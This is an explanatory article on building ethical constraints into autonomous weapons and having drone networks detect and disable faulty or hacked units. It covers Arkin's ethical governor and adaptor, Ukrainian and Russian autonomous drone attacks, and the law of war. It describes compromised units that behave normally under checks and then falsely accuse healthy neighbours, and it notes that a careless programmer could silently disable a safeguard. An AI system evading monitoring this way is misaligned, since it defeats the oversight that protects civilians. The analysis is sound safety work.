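# Building Ethical Constraints into Networks of Autonomous Weapons, and Having the Network Disable Faulty Units

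## What is proposed, and for which weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, and Ukraine and Russia are now trying out small aircraft that carry their own target-recognition software. A two-part proposal aims to make such weapons less dangerous to people they should not hit. First, every weapon carries rules that its computer applies to prevent unlawful or immoral attacks. Second, weapons that operate as a group monitor one another, and the group cuts off and disarms any member that malfunctions or that an enemy has hacked. Engineers could build either part without the other, but the proposal combines them because rules stored inside a weapon can fail along with the weapon.

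Suppose twelve armed drones are searching the edge of a town for enemy vehicles, with no operator connected to them, and one turns toward a hospital a kilometer away. At 20 meters per second, it will arrive in 50 seconds. If the rules on board work, the drone holds its fire and nothing else needs to happen. The second part of the proposal covers cases where the rules fail, for example because the camera software has mistaken an ambulance for an armored truck or somebody has removed the hospital from the stored map. The other eleven drones then have less than a minute to detect that the drone has departed from its orders and to agree that it is the faulty one, though the message accusing it might itself come from a hacked drone. Something then has to stop it, even if the software that would normally obey a stop command has failed.

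The group can also cut off a healthy drone by mistake, for example one that was only flying around a radio mast. This is called a false exclusion. If all twelve drones carry the same faulty map, the safeguard does nothing, because no drone detects anything unusual. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause makes many units fail together.

### Terms

A single weapon or robot in such a group is a unit. Units that exchange data and coordinate form a network, and a swarm is a network with no central controller. Journalists often use "swarm" for any cluster of drones, whether or not the drones communicate. The difference matters for the two attacks described below.

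In September 2026 a UN group of government experts characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components" that together find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called the experts' definition "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). Because the definition covers combinations of more than one weapon, a whole network could presumably count as a single system, which would leave open whether a duty of control applies to each drone or to the group.

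A constraint is a machine-readable rule that forbids, permits or requires an action. Constraints for weapons come mainly from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The most important legal duties here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, so the hospital is not a target. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. An enemy fuel truck parked against the hospital wall may be a lawful target, but striking it there may still be unlawful. The rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and how force may be used in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid any strike within 500 meters of the hospital, whatever is parked there. A computer can easily check whether a strike falls within 500 meters, but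 checking whether harm is excessive is much harder because the law sets no numerical limit.

A faulty unit deviates from its specification by accident, while a compromised unit is one that an adversary controls or has altered. The two can look identical from outside when a drone turns toward a hospital, but they call for different defenses. A broken sensor produces errors whether or not anyone is checking, but an adversary can make a compromised unit behave normally for an hour, answer every query correctly, and then accuse its healthy neighbors. Computer scientists call a unit Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages to others. The term covers both faulty and compromised units, so a method that can handle Byzantine units works without identifying which kind is present.

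Excluding a unit means the network stops trusting its messages and votes, while disabling it removes its ability to use force. An excluded drone can still use force, so one above a hospital is as dangerous to the patients as it was before. A disarmed drone that the network still trusts can keep sending it false positions. The network can readmit a unit it excluded by mistake, but if it disables a drone in flight, the drone may be lost and its explosive charge may come down somewhere.

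### The weapons that exist

The definition of an autonomous weapon covers some old devices. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations notes that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that fire on incoming missiles without a human command. The proposal is aimed at mobile weapons that recognize targets with onboard computers, operate in numbers and may be out of human contact when they strike. It would be of little use for a mine, which has no computer to hold a rule, and of only modest use for a gun with a crew nearby.

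Most of the drones in the war in Ukraine do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because an operator picks the target and machine vision then keeps the drone locked on to it during the last stretch of flight. Two reported attacks involved more autonomy.

The first happened around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. It became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to *New Scientist*. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front with a setting called "Terminator mode" switched on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which relays the interview, nobody was connected to the drones or could see their video. Human-piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found that the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers,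 one truck". Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, gives a toll of at least two combatants.

Kokhanovskyy said of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, the attack was limited only by the area chosen for it, and the drones had no rule for distinguishing combatants from civilians. The evidence is thin, because the account comes from one man who makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since official policy forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. The drones are called autonomous mainly because they had no data link, which also means there may be no video or operator's log to check. The piloted drones could show who was dead, but not what the ten had detected before striking or whether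 they would have struck a farmer. Kokhanovskyy has since moved on to a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires people only at the last step (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

The physical evidence is much better for the second attack. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone to a particular gas station and that its software chose the object to hit in the final stretch. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the station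 and blew up there before reaching one.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) presents several pieces of evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small civilian Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside drones of this type. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could read the stored images of the terrain and the code listing what the system could recognize and attack. Nvidia identified the module from photographs.

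Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, who belong to one side of the war. The reporters photographed modules in two unexploded drones, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Still, a drone without an antenna has no radio operator in its last seconds, and the code shows that it could pick out a target by itself. These two facts support a fairly strong inference that it was doing so on July 6. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

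The two cases differ in how much the software decided. Near Bakhmut, people chose an area and, on Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones attacked whatever they found in it. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the site and a category of object. Neither group was clearly a network in the sense used here. Several reports call the ten Ukrainian drones a swarm, but none describes them exchanging data, and the six Russian drones kept radio silence. If one of the Russian drones had detected that another was about to hit a building, it could not have used radio to report this, vote on it, or send a command to disarm. Armies have a reason to keep radio silence, because it protects drones from jamming and detection, but the second part of the proposal requires giving some of it up.

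The Zaporizhzhia case is also a problem for the first part of the proposal. The drone's operators sent it to a gas station on purpose, and it would have had a built-in rule against striking gas stations only if they or their superiors had wanted one. Such constraints hold a weapon to its owner's standards, so they protect against error and hijacking but do very little to stop an owner who intends the attack. The deaths also seem to have resulted from a steering failure, which a check on target selection alone would not have caught.

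A critic of these weapons nevertheless offers a good argument for loading rules before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once jamming cuts a drone off, only the inputs that people made beforehand still count as human control. If that is right, onboard rules are the last way for human judgment to affect the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz instead concludes that states need binding duties and companies need to face liability, because machine-learning systems respond to their surroundings in ways their designers cannot fully predict. That unpredictability is also a problem for engineers, since a rule can block only what the onboard software recognizes as a breach. Networks raise a further difficulty, according to the same essay, because the law treats each attack as the outcome of a discrete decision, whereas a swarm's decision arises from many sensors and platforms interacting.

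### The legal position

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of armed conflict, including distinction and proportionality, governs them. States have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. The expert group behind the definition quoted above adopted its report, which included elements for a possible instrument, on September 4, 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva in November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block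 legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2:00 on the final Saturday morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to them. On November 21 the conference adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether it will be binding. Designers of constraints will therefore have no internationally agreed list of forbidden attacks to program from before 2028 at the earliest, and any single state can delay one after that.

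### What engineers have built

The pieces of the proposal exist separately, mostly in machines that are not autonomous weapons. The closest example in a current arms program is the United States' Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. The program uses what the United States calls "compliance by design", which Small Wars Journal describes as embedding legal and operational constraints in a system from the outset. The journal also reports that a person still makes the final decision to use force, so the constraints support that decision rather than replacing it. In simulation, researchers have gone further and built an ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed use of force against a set of constraints and blocks any that breaks one.

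The working examples of the second part, having the network disable faulty units, are laboratory groups of small, unarmed robots. They have voted out members that sent false readings, but at walking pace or slower and with nothing at stake. Official policies in some countries already call for the ability to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, but generally on a human operator's order, and such a policy does not supply a mechanism that works on a hacked drone in 50 seconds. No published weapon design appears to combine all the parts of the proposal.

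Doing so would mean solving a series of problems, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Choosing the rules. Somebody has to decide what the drones may never attack, and what they should do about the fuel truck against the hospital wall.
2. Building the rules into one weapon, so that its computer applies them before every use of force.
3. Carrying them across a network. Twelve drones that each cause an acceptable amount of harm may together cause an unacceptable amount.
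4. Detecting a faulty or compromised unit from what its neighbors can observe.
5. Agreeing on which unit it is, when some of the messages may be false.
6. Disabling that unit, and settling who or what may give the order.
7. Withstanding attack, including attempts to turn the disabling mechanism against healthy units, and surviving common-cause failures.
8. Verifying the whole, that is, showing by proof, test or inspection that the system meets its specification, and doing it again whenever a software update changes what the machine can do.

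## Choosing the rules a weapon must follow

Whoever writes constraints for a weapon must first decide how much of the law to include. A maximal design covers everything that the law and the rules of engagement forbid, permit or require, and the weapon's computer uses all of it to decide whether to attack. A minimal design contains a short list of protected things and blocks any attack that would hit one of them. Galliott and Scholz drew this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018) and argued for the minimal design. Jai Galliott is a military ethicist, and Jason Scholz ran an Australian defense research center that has supported a product of this kind.

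### The case for a short list

The 2018 list consists of protected symbols such as the red cross, protected locations, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight, for example because they are wounded. People choose the target and send it to the weapon. If the weapon's sensors then detect something on the list that nobody expected in the area the warhead would affect, the weapon overrides its order and switches to a fail-safe routine. Galliott and Scholz intend this for ordinary munitions as much as for robots, and one of their examples is a missile that strikes a Red Cross facility.

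The check responds only to unexpected things because otherwise an enemy could protect an ammunition depot by painting a red cross on its roof. Under this design, the strike's planners would investigate the cross, decide it was false and approve the target, and the weapon would attack. But a commander could approve an attack on a real hospital in the same way, and the weapon would keep a log for investigators without stopping the attack. The minimal design guards against surprises and mistakes and leaves deliberate decisions to people.

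Galliott and Scholz believe that maximal reasoning would add errors of its own. The computer would have to work from norms that somebody had turned into rules, interpret many kinds of input, and settle conflicts between interests, and any of these steps can go wrong. If a decision needs ten judgments, and the software gets each one right 99 percent of the time with independent errors, all ten will be right only about 90 percent of the time. Conflicts arise because a maximal design includes duties to act as well as prohibitions. A weapon can obey any number of prohibitions by holding its fire, but if one rule requires it to stop a truck bomb and another forbids it to endanger the people on the sidewalk, holding fire breaks the first rule.

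The two designs also fail differently. A minimal check can miss a protected thing and let an attack that people ordered go ahead, or it can block a lawful attack. Only a maximal design can start an attack that nobody ordered, because it determines for itself when force is permissible or obligatory.

This argument is sound for a guided missile but weaker for an autonomous weapon, where the check would screen attacks proposed by software. No planner would have looked at the target beforehand, so it is unclear what would count as unexpected. Engineers could treat every protected thing as unexpected, but then the depot with the painted roof would again be safe from attack.

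Some of the reasoning from 2018 is now out of date. Galliott and Scholz doubted that AI would soon be capable enough for a maximal design, but large models can now reason at length about legal questions. Galliott and Scholz also doubted that powerful enough computers would fit on small, disposable weapons at an acceptable price. That still looks like a limit for a cheap drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

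A short list leaves out a lot. Most civilians wear no emblem, live in unmarked buildings and have no reason to surrender. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hits a bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, but a train carries no protected symbol, so the check could miss it. A gas station has none either, so a minimal check would probably not have stopped the Zaporizhzhia attack. In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz (2020) list complacency and the transfer of responsibility as possible consequences of their design, along with the risk that somebody denies combatants the technology for signaling surrender.

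### Which rules a computer can apply

The easiest constraint to code is a map of forbidden sites with a fixed margin around each, like the 500 meters around the hospital. The weapon must determine its own position and predict where its warhead will land. People make all the judgments beforehand, when they decide which sites go on the map and how wide a margin each one needs. But a map goes out of date. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, Wendell Wallach imagines a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost by satellite navigation. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. If the robot checks only its coordinates, it will blow up the hospital.

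Recognizing an emblem would help in that case if the roof were marked with one. The weapon must pick out a red cross or red crescent from a distance, at an angle and perhaps through smoke, while an enemy may be trying to deceive it. Holding fire whenever the symbol appears requires little judgment. Deciding whether the emblem is genuine, or whether a hospital has lost its protection because soldiers are firing from the windows, requires far more, and the minimal design leaves those questions to the planners.

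Surrender is harder to recognize because it depends on intention. The computer has to infer that a person has stopped fighting from camera images that may show raised arms, a white cloth or a rifle on the ground. A soldier who is lying still may be unconscious or taking aim. Galliott and Scholz include beacons among the signs of surrender. Detecting a beacon's signal would replace most of this inference, but only for soldiers who had a beacon.

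Proportionality is the hardest of all. Let *H* be the civilian harm that an attack is likely to cause and *A* the military advantage it is likely to bring. The legal test has the form *H* ≤ *f*(*A*), where *f*(*A*) is the most harm that advantage can justify. Software can estimate *H*, at least roughly, if it can detect the people near the target, including those indoors. But *A* depends on the commander's plans, which a drone's camera cannot reveal, and the law gives no numbers for *f*. Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, gives an example of the kind of rule a programmer would have to write: if there are fewer than ten children around a terrorist, use force. Noto La Diega objects that it is unclear who could legitimately decide once and for all that one terrorist is worth the lives of nine children.

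A commander could avoid this by setting a fixed limit for a single mission, so that the weapon only has to count. The attack would then stay within the law as long as the limit was no higher than *f*(*A*) for the least valuable target the weapon might attack. In practice, that pushes the limit toward zero. Noto La Diega does not accept that instructions written in advance for hypothetical situations can meet the test. This objection has little force against a limit of zero, because such a limit involves no trade between lives and advantage.

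Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid, is the closest thing to a working minimal design. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier designed to detect signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers produced a 70-page framework for its rules, which the team reviews every six months. The article gives no error rates, and Bornstein works for the company that makes Athena AI.

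Athena alerts an operator rather than blocking the weapon, so it protects people only if the operator acts on the alert. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels like Athena's change what people do. They showed short films to 81 trainee officers, who clicked a mouse to shoot. Some films had correct labels imitating Athena's, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference in clear films or in a second round with blurred ones.

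The researchers' model also implied that most trainees would have shot a person holding a camera in one scene. In the clear version of that scene, with a wrong label on the screen, the model put the chance of a correct decision at 94 percent when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but at 32 percent when the same person held an oddly shaped camera. The experiment used only two basic scenes, and nobody was in danger. Still, it suggests that a check that can block the weapon may do more good than one that only warns.

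### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines will eventually behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. Arkin developed the ethical governor that Galliott and Scholz consider the most advanced attempt at a maximal design. He argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Fear and anger do not affect it. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and its designers can avoid building in the human habit of fitting new information to old expectations. Arkin adds that robots could monitor the soldiers beside them and report violations.

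The evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey in which the US Army Surgeon General's office questioned American soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47 percent) and of the Marines (38 percent) agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

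We can learn little about unlawful attacks from these figures. According to *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), "mistreating" meant stealing, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking somebody. An armed drone is unlikely to steal or kick, so a lower rate of mistreatment by drones would not show that they carry out fewer unlawful attacks. Opinions also differ from acts, as the acting Army surgeon general said at the time, but the claim that troops had not acted on such thoughts is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent who said they had mistreated people. The soldiers were also reporting on their own conduct, and they decided which damage had been necessary.

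*Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* reports a later survey of US soldiers that did ask about deaths. Of 4,645 soldiers, 80 (1.7 percent) said they had been responsible for the death of a noncombatant during the deployment under study. That figure is still not a crime rate, because a lawful attack can kill civilians.

A larger gap in Arkin's case is the lack of matching figures for machines. The survey shows that soldiers could improve, but training is another possible remedy besides robots. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders held 60-to-90-minute discussions about ethics, using clips from war films. Before the training, 13.6 percent of soldiers reported needlessly damaging or destroying private property,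 and a few months afterwards 5.0 percent did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The researchers could not assign soldiers to training at random, so other causes may have contributed, but these are large changes for such brief training.

Arkin's point about self-preservation does not depend on the survey, and it is probably the most convincing of the reasons. However, a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage, since its operator is in no danger either. Arkin answers that people who kill from far away may lose the sense that they are killing human beings.

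Both sides of the debate cite the 1988 disaster in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin blames it partly on the crew's tendency to see what they expected. William Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, puts more weight on the ship's combat computer, which had given the airliner a label that had recently belonged to a descending fighter jet. If that account is right, an autonomous weapon relying on the same data might well have fired too.

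The comparison depends on telling combatants from noncombatants, which Arkin lists among several unsolved problems. When a person still selects the target, supporters of the minimal design have to show only that a missile with the check hits fewer protected things than the same missile without it, and do not have to win this comparison. Engineers could test the missiles on a range.

### Objections of principle

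Many critics argue that applying the rules of distinction and proportionality requires human judgment. Noto La Diega describes a frightened mother who runs toward her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine may register only a person running toward two armed people, because it does not understand her intentions. One reply is that a weapon can hold its fire in uncertain cases. Noto La Diega rightly objects that this would make the weapon much less useful, but an army could accept that. Holding fire is not always harmless, though. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes cases in which there is an ethical objection to restraint itself, because it allows harm that somebody could have foreseen and avoided.

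Fleischman goes further and calls the ethical governor an impossible goal, because a formal system that captured all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant fact, and battles change too fast for that. But soldiers never have such a description either, and Arkin only requires the machine to do better than they do. Better cameras and software have also weakened the part of the objection that concerns perception. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the best image-recognition models often outperform people on narrow tasks when conditions match their training data, although performance can drop quickly when conditions differ.

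Better recognition cannot solve every problem. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* argues that discussions of military AI often confuse technical performance with ethical judgment. A weapon could count every civilian correctly and still have no basis for deciding whether the number was excessive. This is a serious problem for a maximal design. It hardly affects a map or an emblem detector, but it does affect the part of the minimal design that deals with surrender.

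Shany (2025) observes in *Programmed to Obey* that most of the literature is about whether autonomous weapons would violate specific norms of humanitarian law. The objection based on human dignity would remain even if a weapon violated none of these norms. Wallach's version of this objection is that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, which Wallach takes to mean that an authorized person must approve each attack in real time.

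Killing people with artillery arguably shows them no respect either, but the ICRC, writing after a meeting of experts in 2017, offered a way to distinguish the two cases. In its view, there must be a close enough connection between what the user intended and what a specific attack does, in addition to human decisions to develop and activate the weapon. A gunner who fires at a particular trench has that connection, while someone who releases a drone over a town may not know when, where or why it will strike. The ICRC does not reject all autonomy, but it considers the loss of dignity most acute when autonomous weapons target people directly, and suggests that ethics may rule out those weapons altogether.

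This objection is about who chooses the target, so no set of rules, long or short, can answer it. It applies to a drone that picks out soldiers for itself, even with a minimal check, but not to a missile with the same check that people have aimed. Designers could move closer to the ICRC's position by adding a constraint that the weapon may attack only objects, never people. People would still be at risk, since vehicles have people in them, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for objects too.

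Critics also doubt the motives behind this research. Noto La Diega calls the "artificial conscience" a marketing ruse to make the public accept autonomous weapons, and Fleischman suspects that it soothes the consciences of researchers who take military money. The political theorist Elke Schwarz says in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* that the ethical justifications for such weapons do not hold up to scrutiny. Some evidence supports the suspicion. Roberson and colleagues report that Athena's reputation has led to business growth, and Galliott and Scholz present their design partly as a reason not to ban AI in weapons.

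A commercial motive does not show that a check fails. Published error rates would be better evidence, and Galliott and Scholz do call for open access to the code and the training images. But the charge applies to both designs, and the minimal one may be easier to oversell. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its weapon spares anything marked with a red cross, even if the weapon would attack any unmarked house.

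Noto La Diega's remaining arguments mostly concern the maximal design. One is that a small group of programmers would impose its values on people who hold different ones. Another is that a machine with many values would receive conflicting commands. A short list of prohibitions from the existing law of armed conflict largely avoids both problems. Such a list would also be compatible with the ban on autonomous weapons that Noto La Diega wants, because armies could install the same check in missiles that people aim.

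## Building the check into a single weapon

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor in 2009, with money from the US Army Research Office. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that researchers generally credit the group with the first working program for explicit ethical reasoning. The governor sits between the software that controls a weapon and the hardware that fires it. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor either passes the command on or replaces it with something harmless, such as continuing the patrol. Arkin named it after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits.

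### How the governor decides

The governor stores each constraint as a record. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give this one as an example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
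| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | The target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

Another field sorts constraints into classes, such as necessity and proportionality, so that the program can apply them in order. The descriptions let the system report to a commander why it withheld fire, but they play no part in the decision.

Constraints from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory that stays the same from mission to mission. Changing them requires two-key permission, so one person cannot do it alone. The rules of engagement go into a short-term memory that the commander's staff fill for each mission. The governor then works through these steps:

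1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data, the mission map and any outside intelligence into logical assertions, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a medical facility. It does this afresh for every proposal.
3. It checks how certain the identification is. The vision system gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty *λ*. Planners set a threshold *τ* for each class before the mission. Below the threshold there is no attack, although the weapon may move to get a better view.
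4. It tests the prohibitions, and every one must be false. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner.
5. It tests the obligations, and at least one must be true.
6. It looks for a way of attacking that keeps civilian harm proportionate.
7. It releases the attack if all the tests succeed. Otherwise it suppresses the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

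Let *P*₁ to *Pₘ* be the active prohibitions and *O*₁ to *Oₙ* the active obligations. Let *D* be the expected civilian damage, and *L*(*N*) the most damage that a target of military necessity *N* can justify. An attack goes ahead only if

*λ* ≥ *τ*, and no *Pᵢ* is true, and some *Oⱼ* is true, and *D* ≤ *L*(*N*).

The test for obligations makes the weapon more restrained, even though a rule that obliges a weapon to attack sounds more dangerous than one that merely permits it. The weapon cannot fire unless someone has loaded an obligation that fits the target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate, because they want a person to have stated in advance which targets the mission requires. Other designers leave this step out. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*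 (2026) presents coded rules that sometimes permit a robot to use a taser but never oblige it to. The rules gave correct outputs in all five test scenarios, although the original test program had marked some of them as failures.

For proportionality, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position, rejects those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that is still too much harm, it moves to a less powerful weapon and searches again. A table sets the limit:

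| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's group describes these values as purely hypothetical. The table serves as *f* in the legal test *H* ≤ *f*(*A*), but somebody still has to make the hard judgments by giving each target a number from 1 to 5 and deciding where low damage ends and medium begins. The software only looks up the answer. At level 5 the table allows any amount of damage, whereas under the law civilian harm can be excessive however valuable the target is.

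An earlier version of the published algorithm went straight from the proportionality calculation to the attack, with no branch for when the search fails. The accompanying text described the right behavior, and Arkin and colleagues later added the missing branch.

### Two simulated attacks

Both demonstrations use an unmanned aircraft that flies a fixed route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two marked zones. The control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so only the governor can prevent an attack. The targets have a military necessity of 2.

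In one simulation, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor generates assertions that the target is identified, lies inside a zone, is a gathering of soldiers and is near a cultural landmark. The last assertion triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, and the governor blocks the attack. The scenario is based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The program made the same decision as the military, but its designers already knew that decision when they classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks.

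In the other simulation, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. At first no prohibition applies, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does. The governor begins with a guided bomb. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and eventually finds one that spares both. No position rules out civilian casualties, and the governor approves an attack that may kill the people in the taxi. Its rules allow this because level 2 permits low collateral damage, and the law does not forbid every civilian death either.

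The search procedure is easier to criticize than the outcome. Arkin's group intended it to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must actively reduce the danger to civilians, but the search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position. In the hypothetical data, the bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile has a 20 percent chance and endangers them within 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the program doesn't compare the two weapons once the bomb passes.

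The hospital rule has a similar gap. The governor checks whether the building lies inside the radius of structural damage, which is 500 feet for the bomb. A strike 1,000 feet from a hospital would not violate the rule, even though the patients would be inside the casualty radius, and they would count only toward collateral damage.

### What the simulations do not test

Everything described so far ran in a simulator called MissionLab. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supply the necessary information about the target up front, so they test the governor's logic but not its ability to identify targets. Arkin and colleagues state that they assume accurate identification, and concede that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. Cameras and software have improved a lot since then, but the governor's output still cannot be better than the assertions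 it receives.

A certainty threshold of 95 percent protects people only if the certainty figure accounts for how rare real targets are in that place. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its software recognizes 95 percent of the military vehicles and mislabels 5 percent of the civilian ones. It will flag about 59 vehicles as military, and about 50 of those will be civilian.

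Missing evidence is worse, because the prohibitions then fail to block attacks they should block. The rule about cultural property blocks an attack only if the governor has an assertion that a landmark is nearby. If the map omits the landmark and the camera does not recognize it, the governor has no such assertion, so it evaluates the prohibition as false and allows the attack. Designers could instead require evidence that the area is clear, but the governor would then block many lawful attacks. An enemy may also try to mislead the sensors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which cites the governor in a discussion of weapons with built-in limits, notes that a machine-learning model used to decide whether a weapon may fire has to withstand deliberate deception.

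Another gap is that the governor evaluates each attack separately, so ten attacks that each cause low damage would all pass, regardless of the total damage. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) finds the same limit in this whole family of designs, which evaluate single actions or short plans. It proposes a running measure of how far a machine's behavior has strayed over time. Arkin's group had already built a simpler running total, called the ethical adaptor.

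### The ethical adaptor

After each attack, the adaptor compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage that sensors and people on the ground report. It then adds points to a total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. During a mission, only an operator can lower the total. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, with the lowest for the most destructive class, and the adaptor switches a class off once the total passes its threshold. When the total reaches a maximum, set here at 100, the adaptor switches off all weapons until an operator overrides it or people review the mission, but the robot can still do reconnaissance.

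In the worked example, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian harm. Two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

Each death counts 1 point, one step of civilian casualties beyond the permitted level counts 50, and one step of excess damage to buildings counts 25. The factor of 0.75 applies to missions of medium importance; on a highly important mission it would be 0.5, so the same deaths would add fewer points. The total passes the threshold for bombs, so the helicopter continues with its missiles and a chain gun. When a missile attack kills more civilians than predicted, the total reaches the maximum and the adaptor disarms the helicopter.

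Arkin and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary placeholders, but they still show how much the total depends on the values chosen. The two deaths contribute 1.5 of the 57.75 points. If the governor had predicted them and the table had permitted them, they would have added only those 1.5 points, and it would take 134 such deaths for the total to pass 100. The full formula also gives friendly casualties infinite weight, so when there are none, it multiplies zero by infinity. In standard computer arithmetic, the result is an undefined value that never exceeds any threshold, so a careless programmer could disable the safeguard without noticing.

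The adaptor makes the next explosion smaller but does not identify the cause of the error. If the camera mistook a bus for an army truck, the weapon will hit the next bus too, with a smaller missile. The design also works only on weapons that can attack more than once, which excludes drones that destroy themselves on their targets, like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

### The responsibility advisor

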